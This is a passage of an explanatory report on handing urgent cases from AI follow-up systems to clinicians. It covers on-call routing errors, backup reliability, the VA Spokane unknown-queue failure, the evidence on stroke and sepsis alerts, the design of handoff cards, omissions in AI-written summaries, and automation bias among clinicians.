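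Shift changes are the most predictable cause of such errors, since a lookup that is right at 18:52 can be wrong at 19:00. Cover arrangements are harder to catch because two surgeons may swap a Friday by text message without telling anyone who maintains the rota. An outdated directory can also list a doctor's old phone number. Clinicians surveyed in *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* rated several ways to stop test results being missed, and gave the best rating to a standard procedure for results that arrive while the clinician who ordered the test is away.

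Gupta and Khanna's own hospital, in San Francisco, responded by giving each service a permanent virtual pager number and displaying it at the top of the patient's record. At shift change, the incoming doctor forwards that number to a personal pager. The software also warns staff if a patient has no primary team or more than one. Staff send over 1,000 messages a day this way and like the system, although Gupta and Khanna give no error rate. Its weak point is the forwarding. If the incoming doctor forgets to do it, messages keep going to the doctor who has left, so the handoff log should include the time of each forwarding.

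A routing error can also be in the software's settings, where no clinician would notice it. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (Singh, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) investigated why many positive bowel-cancer screening tests at the Houston hospital got no response. Patients often returned their test cards before anyone had entered an electronic order. To complete the order, laboratory staff listed a laboratory colleague as the requester, expecting the software to copy the result to the patient's primary care clinician. A wrong setting prevented this, and over a third of positive results never reached that clinician.

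The investigators found the fault by tracing unanswered results backwards. Before the repair, 29.9% of results sent only to the laboratory had no timely follow-up. After it, the rate for results ordered in the same way was 5.4%, close to the rate for ordinary orders. The delivery records had been accurate even before the repair, because each message had reached the recipient the software chose.

### Push message, phone call, shared queue or live transfer

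A push message to a phone is fast and has an automatic timestamp, but the recipient has to look at the phone, and messages compete for attention. *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* reports that the odds of a hospital clinician placing an order for the wrong patient were 10% higher on days when the clinician handled 61 secure messages than on days with none. The link may not be causal, but it is a reason to reserve push messages for cases that need a quick answer.

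A telephone call lets the caller hear immediately whether the clinician accepts or refuses the handoff. In the Houston imaging study, the odds of missed follow-up were 88% lower when the radiologist also spoke to a clinician. Singh and colleagues think this was probably because radiologists phoned only about the most dangerous findings, which would have got attention anyway. A voicemail proves only that a message was delivered. If nobody records who answered and what they agreed to, the only record of a successful call is its duration in a phone log.

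A shared queue handles shift changes better, because whoever is on duty can see the waiting cases. It fails when everyone assumes a colleague is watching it, so each shift needs a named owner. In one American programme, nurses at a remote centre reviewed hourly risk scores for ward patients in 19 hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after an alert, its patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients in hospitals that did not yet have the programme. The hospitals were not randomised, and they also added staff.

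That staffing is easy to leave out of the budget. In *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026) propose that AI-drafted text in primary care go first to a queue for advanced practice nurses, who pass risky cases to physicians. They want hospitals to treat routing rules as a patient-safety measure and give the nurses protected time. Protected time is even more important for staff who handle urgent handoffs, since the drafts in this proposal can usually wait an hour.

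In a live transfer, the system keeps the patient on the line until a clinician picks up. This would have worked for the knee patient, who was already on the phone at 18:52. A live transfer removes the delay between sending and reading a message, and the clinician can ask the next question immediately. But a surgeon in the middle of an operation can't take the call, and a patient on hold may hang up. A triage nurse is a more realistic recipient, and the system could switch to another route if nobody answers within perhaps two minutes.

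Sending a case to several people may not be safer than relying on one. In Houston, the odds of missed follow-up were about twice as high when two clinicians received an imaging alert as when one did. Seven of the clinicians whom the researchers telephoned said, without being asked, that somebody else was responsible. The comparison is not entirely fair, because second alerts went out mainly when a trainee, a specialist or a covering doctor had ordered the test, and those cases may be harder to follow up anyway.

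The solution is to notify several people but let only one accept. HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows* describes a pattern in which each potential performer gets a separate task and one accepts. The software should then withdraw the other tasks and show everyone which clinician has the case. For the knee patient, a sensible arrangement would be a live transfer to a nurse who can send an ambulance, along with a message to the on-call surgeon, the only person who can accept the surgical handoff.

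### Why a shared directory weakens the backup

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the software picks the right clinician 98% of the time, 99% of messages reach the device, and clinicians read 90% of delivered messages in time. If the three steps are independent, a single attempt succeeds 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 87.3% of the time. For about one urgent patient in eight, the right clinician would not read the message in time, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

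With a backup, the handoff fails only if both attempts fail. If the backup works as well as the first attempt and shares nothing with it, this happens in 0.127 × 0.127 = 0.016 of cases, so the success rate rises to 98.4%.

If the backup uses the same directory, the two attempts no longer fail independently. In the 2% of cases where the directory lists the wrong person, both attempts go to the wrong person. In the other 98%, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, and both fail with probability 0.109 × 0.109 = 0.012. The overall success rate is therefore 0.98 × 0.988 = 0.968.

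| Arrangement | Success | Missed per 1,000 handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 87.3% | 127 |
| Backup with the same directory | 96.8% | 32 |
| Fully independent backup | 98.4% | 16 |

With a shared directory, the directory itself causes 20 of the 32 misses. Further reminders sent through that directory won't help those patients and can't raise the success rate above 98%.

The invented 98% may also be too high. With the 14% error rate from Toronto, a single attempt would succeed 76.6% of the time. A backup that uses the same directory would raise this to 85.0%, and an independent backup would raise it to 94.5%. The worse the directory, the more a hospital gains from a second source, such as a switchboard operator who knows who is in the building.

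In practice, the two attempts are rarely fully independent. Both routes may depend on one phone network. If a road accident has put every surgeon in theatre, Dr A and the next surgeon may both miss the message for the same reason. So the 98.4% is best treated as an upper limit for two attempts at these rates.

The event that starts the backup matters as much as its route. If the independent backup started only when delivery failed, it would miss messages that were delivered but unread or delivered to the wrong person, and overall success would be about 88.2%, hardly better than with no backup. A timer that stops only on acceptance would start the backup after all three kinds of failure. Even so, about 111 in every 1,000 patients would reach a clinician only through the backup, after the first deadline, so that deadline has to be short enough for them too.

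### Orders that went to an unmonitored queue

The largest documented failure of this kind, which involved no AI, came after a Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using a new EHR from Cerner in October 2020. *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), by the VA Office of Inspector General, reports that by June 2021 the software had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for X-rays, appointments and other care.

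A clinician placing an order had to choose a location from a drop-down list that included locations the software had not matched to that type of order. If the clinician chose one of these, the software accepted the signature, showed the order as successful and put it in a holding list called the "unknown queue". The intended service never received it. Hospital staff did not know the queue existed, and they could not generate their own report of its contents until March 2022.

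The problem came to light when some patients asked about X-ray appointments that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported missing orders, and the next day Cerner's support staff found over 2,000 of them. The VA's clinical reviewers later carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases of harm: two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, the lost order was for psychiatric follow-up of a homeless man at risk of suicide. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and was hospitalised.

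The VA's Deputy Secretary disputed the report, arguing that data-entry errors were the main reason for unfulfilled orders and that the radiology orders, 77% of the total, should not have been counted. VA OIG replied that the old EHR had prevented clinicians from signing invalid orders, and that staff had to deal with each radiology order. The inspectors have the better argument on data-entry errors, because people will always pick some wrong items from a list, and the new software hid the mistake from the person best placed to correct it.

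Repairs were slow. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022. At a meeting on 23 June 2022, the head of the VA's EHR programme said the queue held 28 orders on average. VA OIG inspectors had checked that morning and found 522. VA OIG made two recommendations. It closed the one on why Cerner had not told the VA about the queue as not implemented. In February 2023 it closed the other, on evaluating the queue and the repairs, as implemented.

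An AI system that routes cases by department or role could fail in the same way if a clinic closed or changed its name. The sender needs to receive an error when a handoff can't be delivered. Each handoff also needs an acceptance deadline. Deadlines would have exposed the Spokane failure even if no one knew about the queue, because thousands of orders would have passed their deadlines with no one accepting them. For less urgent cases, a daily comparison of handoffs sent with handoffs accepted shows which ones no one has accepted.

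### Response times in stroke and sepsis

Stroke has the best evidence on whether AI alerts speed up care, because treatment is urgent and hospitals already time each step. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in four Houston-area stroke centres. The software checked brain scans for a blocked large artery and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, usually within five minutes of the scan. The centres switched on the alerts one after another, in a largely random order, so the researchers could separate their effect from general improvement over time.

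Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* points out that the trial found no significant gain in patients' independence after 90 days, though it was too small to rule one out. The phone app also gave the team the scans and a group chat, so the time saved can't all be credited to the alert. The trial measured when treatment started but did not report when a particular doctor accepted the case.

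Later results have been mixed. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 265 patients before and after two Catalan hospitals began sharing AI scan results with stroke specialists at a larger centre. The median time from arrival to the transfer request was 59 minutes before and 61 minutes after, and the adjusted difference was not significant. These hospitals already telephoned a specialist about every suspected stroke, which may be why another notification made little difference. Patients reached treatment about 31 minutes sooner, but the researchers link this to the local hospitals doing more of the detailed scans themselves, which avoided repeat scans after transfer.

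*Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* cites a prospective study of bleeding in the brain in which AI triage did not shorten the time radiologists took to report scans. Together, these studies suggest that an alert saves time where it replaces a slow or unreliable way of reaching someone, but saves much less where a phone call already works.

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, provide more direct evidence on response. The TREWS system asked clinicians to enter an evaluation after each alert, and entering an evaluation is closer to acceptance than opening a message is. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians in five hospitals evaluated 53% of 31,591 alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They entered no evaluation for roughly 3,500 alerts, although some of those patients' doctors may have acted anyway.

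According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomised, so the clinicians who responded quickly, and their patients, may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A randomised study of 598 patients with sepsis in one emergency department compared standard care with an AI warning that also notified a pharmacist automatically. Taj and colleagues report in their review of nine deployed systems that the time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Unlike a general alert to "the team", the notification gave the pharmacist a specific job, preparing the drug. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such systems seems to depend as much on how alerts are routed and acted on as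 on the model's accuracy.

Better patient outcomes do not prove that alerts reached the right clinician. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals, where alerts appeared in the EHR but no rule required anyone to respond. After the hospitals introduced the system, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. Yet the times from alert to critical care and to stronger antibiotics did not fall significantly, and the researchers did not report whether staff acknowledged the alerts. Four of the nine authors work for the company that makes the system. The alerts may have helped in ways that these two times don't capture, or something else may have improved over the same period.

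### Why the message to Dr A failed

At 18:52, the software correctly sent the handoff to Dr A, the surgeon on call. Dr A went off duty at 19:00, but the software had checked who was on call only once, when it sent the handoff, so it spent the last seven minutes of the deadline waiting for the wrong person.

To fix this, the software should keep an open handoff attached to the role. It should repeat the lookup whenever the rota changes, or check at the start whether the recipient's shift will end before the deadline. If Dr B took over as on-call surgeon at 19:00, the message could have moved to Dr B then. Dr B accepted the case four minutes after the backup started. At the same speed, acceptance would have come at 19:04, a minute before the text message about exercise went out, instead of at 19:11.

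The timeline does not show why Dr A didn't open the message in the first eight minutes. An investigator would look for a delivery receipt. If there is none, the fault may be in the phone, the network or the directory entry. If the message did arrive, Dr A may have been operating or the app may have made no sound, and the remedy would be a live call or a theatre nurse who answers the surgeon's phone.

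Dr A did not miss a deadline, because seven of the 15 minutes remained when the shift ended. Dr A also did not know about the case, so could not have mentioned the patient when briefing Dr B. The system should therefore show the incoming surgeon a list of open handoffs at the start of the shift, so that the surgeon does not have to rely on a colleague's memory.

The backup worked because the switchboard had its own rota, which listed Dr B. If the system had reused the address it found at 18:52, the second attempt would also have gone to Dr A.

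## Passing on the patient's context without losing what matters

Dr A did not brief Dr B, so Dr B had only the handoff package to rely on between accepting the case at 19:11 and calling the patient at 19:14.

### What clinicians tell each other

Hospitals already have formats for passing a patient from one clinician to another. One of the most common is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which puts the reason for the call first and the request last. A nurse phoning the surgeon about the knee patient might say that the patient has calf pain and breathlessness (situation), had knee surgery five days ago (background), may have a clot in the lung (assessment) and needs to go to hospital now (recommendation).

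I-PASS is a format for shift changes. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. Contingency planning covers what might go wrong and what to do about it. In the synthesis, the receiving clinician restates the case, so the sender can correct any misunderstanding.

The best-known evidence for I-PASS is a 2014 study in several training programmes for children's doctors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that after the programmes adopted it, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (injuries that better care would have avoided) fell by 30%. The study compared periods before and after the change, and the programmes introduced training along with the format, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. It is also less certain that experienced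 physicians keep using I-PASS or benefit as much as trainees. The results apply to handoffs between two people who can question each other, which a surgeon reading a message from software usually can't do.

Both formats leave gaps when the sender is an AI system.

| What the clinician needs | Place in SBAR | Place in I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system handed over the case | Situation | Patient summary |
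| How urgent it is | Situation, if the sender mentions it | Illness severity |
| The facts, with their sources and times | Background, often without sources | Patient summary, often without sources |
| What the patient said, separate from what the AI inferred | None | None |
| What the AI has done, scheduled or told the patient | None | Partly the action list |
| What nobody knows | None | Partly situation awareness |
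| What the clinician should do | Recommendation | Action list |

A nurse can fill these gaps in conversation. If the surgeon asks whether the patient really complained of breathlessness, the nurse can confirm it. Nurses also rarely have automatic text messages about to go out. An AI system has to include information such as what the patient reported and which messages are scheduled in the package from the start.

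### Transcript, summary, card or link

A package can take four basic forms.

| Form | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Several minutes of reading | The clinician misses the one sentence that matters. |
| Generated summary | Checking it against the source | The text reads well but lacks an important fact, and nothing marks the gap. |
| Structured card | Designing the right fields for each kind of case | A fact that fits no field disappears, or a blank field looks like a normal finding. |
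| Link to the live record | Logging in and searching | The clinician doesn't open it, or the record changes after the decision. |

Even a full transcript may have gaps, because software usually writes it. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) classifies transcription errors as deletions, substitutions, additions and speech assigned to the wrong person. If the follow-up system asks "Are you short of breath?" and the transcript omits the patient's "Yes", the symptom goes unrecorded. A hospital that relies on transcripts should therefore keep the recordings as well.

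A link to the patient's record gives the clinician the latest information, but finding it takes time, and Dr B had three minutes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found clinicians spend over five minutes reviewing one patient's chart and that notes grew 60% longer in a decade. The record may also contain nothing about the phone call unless the follow-up system writes to it.

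For an urgent case, the best starting point is probably a short card that links each fact to its source, either a moment in the call or an entry in the record. Dr B can then act on the card alone and open the source of anything that looks wrong. The full transcript can be attached for whoever takes over later.

### DxDirector's escalation card

One published system, DxDirector-7B, comes close to this design. It is a language model that directs a diagnosis from the patient's first vague complaint and asks physicians only for what software can't do, such as physical examinations and blood tests. In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) pair it with a second model that checks every step against a list of dangerous situations, including shock, stroke and suicidal intent. The list comes from the policies of leading Chinese hospitals. At each step the second model rates the case green or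 red.

A red rating halts the diagnostic model, which may then summarise the case but not suggest or interpret more tests. The software gives the physician a card with the patient's main complaint, the most recent facts, and the danger rules the case matched, with their thresholds. The card separates physicians' observations from the model's inferences. The second model also selects only the context the physician needs and leaves out speculation. The diagnostic model does nothing further until a physician explicitly acknowledges the card.

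The matched rule is the most useful part of this card. A physician who sees that a potassium level of 6.8 crossed a stated limit can check the reason for the alarm in seconds. However, the card has no field for what the software has told the patient, what remains unknown or what the physician should do. The system also waits only for acknowledgement, which is weaker than acceptance. The model can't make things worse while it is halted, but the design sets no deadline for acknowledgement, so the patient may be left waiting.

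The researchers altered 500 cases to include a danger. The system caught 98.6% of the dangerous cases, and 92.5% of its alarms were correct. It also raised an alarm for all ten real emergency patients in a separate test. Both tests measured whether the system noticed the danger, not what physicians understood from the card.

### What AI summaries leave out

Many developers will choose a generated summary instead, because a language model can write one for any case without anyone designing fields. Most of the evidence on these summaries comes from hospital stays, not urgent handoffs.

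MedAgentBrief, developed at Stanford, drafts the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the software first writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then works through the other notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it looks for claims that the notes don't support.

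Eleven physicians tried the discharge-summary software in one Stanford inpatient unit in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 8 May 2026, according to Stanford University (2026). The software wrote 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of those discharges. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented statements) in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that it posed no risk.

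These results are reassuring for discharge summaries but less so for handoffs. The Stanford physicians were writing up a stay on their own unit, so they had a good chance of noticing a gap. A surgeon who has never heard of the patient can't notice that a symptom is missing, and the tags don't help because they let a reader check only what is in the summary. Some summaries also did not fully convey that a diagnosis was uncertain or that there were competing explanations. This omission matters for handoffs because uncertainty is often the reason an AI system hands over a case.

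Ten physicians at UC San Diego commented on 147 summaries from a tool in their EHR, and omissions also outnumbered hallucinations there, by 46 to 5. Kahl and colleagues report that one summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. Another summary described a narrowed heart valve as moderate when a specialist's note had described it as severe. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could process only a few notes at a time, which explains some of the gaps.

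*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and an older model on 100 emergency visits. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% had omissions.

Newer models still leave information out of summaries, and readers may not notice. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built software to find these omissions, training it on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and a language model then checks which of them the AI-written summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of 5.6 omissions per summary were confirmed as clinically meaningful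 by at least one clinician.

MedAgentBrief used the same model, yet physicians in its pilot noted omissions in only a quarter of summaries. The two studies defined and counted omissions differently, and MedAgentBrief's extra steps may have helped. But people probably also notice more omissions when someone points them out, which would explain part of the difference. OmitEHR takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary, so a hospital could run a similar check before an urgent handoff. It would need retraining for phone calls, and because it learns from clinicians' past summaries, it may miss whatever they usually leave out.

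Clinicians also leave information out of their notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, 58% of their notes lacked the item missing from the AI draft, which suggests that many of these items were unimportant. The drafts also contained one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

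Studies of AI-written handoff notes are fewer and smaller. At UCLA, two clinicians read out five simulated handoffs from the operating room to intensive care, and software filled in a checklist from what they said. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, found 18 errors in the five notes: seven wrong entries, five omissions, three additions and three facts in the wrong place. In one note the software replaced phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, with ephedrine. In another it changed "minimal" blood loss to "minimal (~50 mL)", a figure nobody had given. Five notes are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that working from speech adds errors, because the software has to recognise the words before it can summarise them.

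Three hospitals in Taiwan use a language model to draft nursing handovers, which nurses edit and confirm. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that nurses spent less time on each patient's document. The study did not compare the drafts with the nurses' final versions, leaving that to future work, so the number of errors the nurses had to correct is unknown.

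Timing is another weak point. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, three evaluators, who didn't know who had written each version, compared medical histories of 20 children with orthopaedic problems. ChatGPT-4o's versions scored lower than people's on the order of events, spatial consistency and the description of the accident. When a patient may have a clot, one of the first things a surgeon will want to know is when the breathlessness began.

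### The argument for a governed patient record

Each time software calls a language model, it assembles some text about the patient for the model to process. That text is lost after the model answers unless another system stores it. Pissarra and Souza (2026) argue in *Generated Context versus Governed State* that text assembled for one call can't support accountable care over time, however good the summary or the model is.

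Their argument depends on what they mean by accountable. For any conclusion about a patient, an outsider must be able to do three things:

- **Reconstruct the evidence the system had at the time.** This requires a permanent store that records when each item arrived. A discharge summary about events in January looks the same whether it reached the system in January or February.
- **Tell observation from inference, and a negative result from a missing one.** This requires the system to store its conclusions separately from the evidence, and to record how each observation came about. "Tested negative" and "never tested" can otherwise leave the same blank.
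- **Tell whether the conclusion is about a cause or only an association.** The system has to attach this label when it reaches the conclusion, because nobody can reliably add it later.

Longer context windows and better prompts provide none of this by themselves, so Pissarra and Souza call for a persistent "governed" record of the patient's state, with sources, a history of corrections, and rules about who may change it.

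The examples are more persuasive than the general argument. In one, a hospital's medication list includes apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, but a later list from the patient's clinic does not, perhaps because the clinic never heard about the admission. Software that retrieves only one list will give a confident answer that doesn't show the conflict. A governed record would keep both lists and mark the conflict as unresolved. In another, "no known allergies" may mean that nobody asked, that the patient said there were none, that tests were negative or that the allergy list was unavailable.

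In the paper's longest example, a doctor in 2024 asks whether a patient can safely have contrast dye for a scan. That depends on the patient's kidney function. The latest kidney result in the system, from January 2022, is nearly normal. An outside laboratory tested the patient in 2023, but the result never arrived. The right answer is that current kidney function is unknown and a quick blood test would measure it. A system that relies on the latest available result may tell the doctor to go ahead.

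The conclusion warrants caution. Pissarra and Souza acknowledge that it follows largely from how they define accountability. They report no experiment, and they work for a company that sells part of the architecture they recommend. A hospital could also meet their first requirement more cheaply by saving every prompt, source document and answer with a timestamp. This record would persist outside the model, so it fits their argument, but it is far less than the system they propose.

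*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. Thirteen students played a computer game for ten minutes, delivering medicines and messages to patients in different rooms, then each wrote a report for whoever would take over. The game's log recorded their movements and deliveries but not their conversations with patients. The researchers combined each student's report with the log in two ways. One method put both into a single prompt for a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The other converted them into a list of facts with sources, matched the facts and identified conflicts before asking the same model to write the report.

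The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save a successor and how much effort its false statements would waste. The two methods saved a similar amount of searching, but the median effort wasted on false statements was 46 units with the structured method and 180 with the single prompt. When they repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the single prompt did at least as well as the structured method.

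The accuracy advantage of explicit structure may therefore shrink as models improve. The experiment did not test the accountability argument, since nobody tried to reconstruct from the reports what the system had known. On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' own reports contained advice, warnings or strategy, which did not fit well into the structured method's rigid fields. A card should therefore include a short free-text field.

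For a single phone call, a saved package with sources, times and labelled gaps is probably enough. The case for a governed record is stronger when an AI system follows a patient for months. If a nurse corrects an allergy in one saved summary, the old entry remains in the others, and the next model call may use it.

### Two packages for the knee patient

Suppose that the hospital's discharge list includes apixaban, but at 18:49, early in the call, the patient says they stopped taking it on Wednesday. A poor package might read:

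> Knee surgery patient, day 5, reports leg discomfort and mild shortness of breath, likely due to muscle strain and reduced fitness. On apixaban. No known allergies. Patient informed that the team will follow up. Please review. Full transcript attached.

It reads like a competent clinical note, but each sentence could mislead Dr B. The patient never called the breathlessness mild. "Likely due to muscle strain" is the model's guess, but it looks like a clinical assessment, which could lead to automation bias. The apixaban entry comes from the discharge list and makes a clot seem less likely, although the patient has stopped taking the drug. Nobody asked about allergies. "Please review" could mean tonight or next week. The text message about exercise is missing.

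A good package, as Dr B should see it at 19:11, would be a card like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for handoff | Calf pain and breathlessness after knee surgery. This combination always goes to a surgeon. |
| Urgency | Emergency. The patient reported both symptoms at 18:52, 19 minutes ago. |
| Patient's words | 18:49: "I stopped the blood thinner on Wednesday." 18:52: "My calf hurts and I can't get my breath, even sitting down." |
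| Hospital record | Knee surgery five days ago (operation note). Apixaban twice a day (discharge list, Tuesday). **Conflicts with the patient's account.** |
| AI inference | Possible clot in the lung. No clinician has assessed this. |
| AI actions | 18:52: sent the case to Dr A, who did not respond. 18:53: told the patient that a surgeon would phone, but did not advise calling an ambulance. 19:05: sent a routine text telling the patient to keep exercising. |
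| Unknown | Nobody has measured the patient's pulse or oxygen level. The AI did not ask about chest pain, allergies or whether the patient is alone. |
| Request | Phone the patient now, decide whether to send an ambulance, and correct the exercise advice. |

Dr B can read this in about a minute. The software could fill in most fields directly from the call, the record and its own log, which leaves less for a language model to get wrong.

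This card differs from the one Dr A should have received. At 18:52 the text message was still in the queue, so Dr A's card would have listed it as due at 19:05, and Dr A could have asked to have it cancelled. The software therefore has to update the package each time it sends the case to someone new, and keep every version.

### Measuring what the clinician learned

There is no generally accepted way to measure handoff quality. As Bishop and colleagues note, researchers have mostly judged formats such as I-PASS by the number of medical errors that follow, and one validated questionnaire measures only how good staff think their handoffs are. A hospital can learn more from three simpler measures.

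The simplest method is a checklist of critical items. Surgeons decide in advance what every package for a suspected clot must contain. A reviewer listens to the recording, reads the record and marks each item on the checklist as correct, wrong or missing in the package. The reviewer has to start from the recording because nobody can find an omission by reading the package alone. Software can do part of this work. The UCLA system compares each note with a list of 38 items and flags any items that nobody discussed, although its transcription errors have sometimes made the flags wrong.

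Checklists work for human handoffs too. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* describes an audit at a Sudanese hospital in which observers scored doctors' handoffs against the I-PASS checklist. Doctors stated how ill the patient was in 21.6% of 37 handoffs before training and in at least 68% of 74 handoffs afterward.

An average score across items can hide dangerous packages. If a package needs eight critical items and each is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are correct in only about 66% of packages (0.95⁸). For 95% of packages to be fully correct, each item would have to be correct about 99.4% of the time. A hospital should therefore report the share of packages with every critical item correct.

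A complete package can still fail if the clinician misreads it. Read-back, the last step of I-PASS, tests for this during the handoff. Before calling the patient, Dr B might say to the switchboard operator, "Possible clot in the lung, off apixaban since Wednesday, told to exercise at 19:05. I'm calling now." This takes about ten seconds, and the operator can compare it with the card. Tapping a button marked "I have read this" is much weaker evidence that Dr B has understood it. Even a good read-back shows only that Dr B took in the facts, not that Dr B went on to check them.

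Asking the receiver questions is the most direct measure, but it suits drills better than emergencies. The hospital gives surgeons a package for an invented patient, takes it away after a minute and asks whether the patient takes a blood thinner, what the system has told the patient to do, and whether the patient has any allergies. The right answer to the allergy question is that nobody asked the patient, and a surgeon who says "none" has mistaken missing information for a finding that the patient has no allergies. The hospital can randomly give half the surgeons the card and half the summary to find out which works better for its own staff.

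## Showing that the clinician assessed the case

A surgeon can answer every question in a drill like this and still accept a real case without thinking about it. For the knee patient, the record contains Dr B's name and the times of the acceptance and the phone call. It would look the same whether Dr B had weighed every fact on the card or only glanced at the AI's suggestion of a clot.

The AI was right this time, so the difference did no harm. But if Dr B had received the poor package, which attributed the symptoms to muscle strain, and had phoned to tell the patient to rest, the record would show the same name and times.

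Bulk approval makes the problem worse. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes reviewers at US health insurers who study the most complex claims and approve the rest in batches, while the software records a name and a time for each. CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in this criticism, produced the article. Still, since July 2026, Arizona law has required a medical director to individually review any denial of care as medically unnecessary and exercise independent judgement, and a name and a time can't show that the director did so.

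### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

The most direct evidence on automation bias comes from a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult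 the AI.

Even immediate feedback may not prevent the bias. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject 21 recommendations each, 11 of them deliberately wrong. After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right. They still rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones, even though on average they trusted the wrong ones less. A clinician's stated doubts therefore don't guarantee that they will reject bad advice. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences.

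Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced clinicians less, but their accuracy can still fall sharply. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a much smaller effect in radiography, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students.

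Most of these experiments included far more AI errors than a good system would make. In a randomised crossover trial of AI help for pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the model's wrong answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises another reassuring study, of nearly 800 people. Primary care physicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions held steady when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, although they deferred to it more if they saw its answer before forming their own view.

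The size of the bias therefore depends on the task, the clinician's experience and the order in which information appears. A hospital can't apply a figure from one of these trials to its own surgeons.

### Who takes the blame

If the patient in the muscle-strain version died, an inquiry would find Dr B's name beside the decision. The entry would not show that the software wrote the misleading summary or that the hospital decided how many patients Dr B had to cover.

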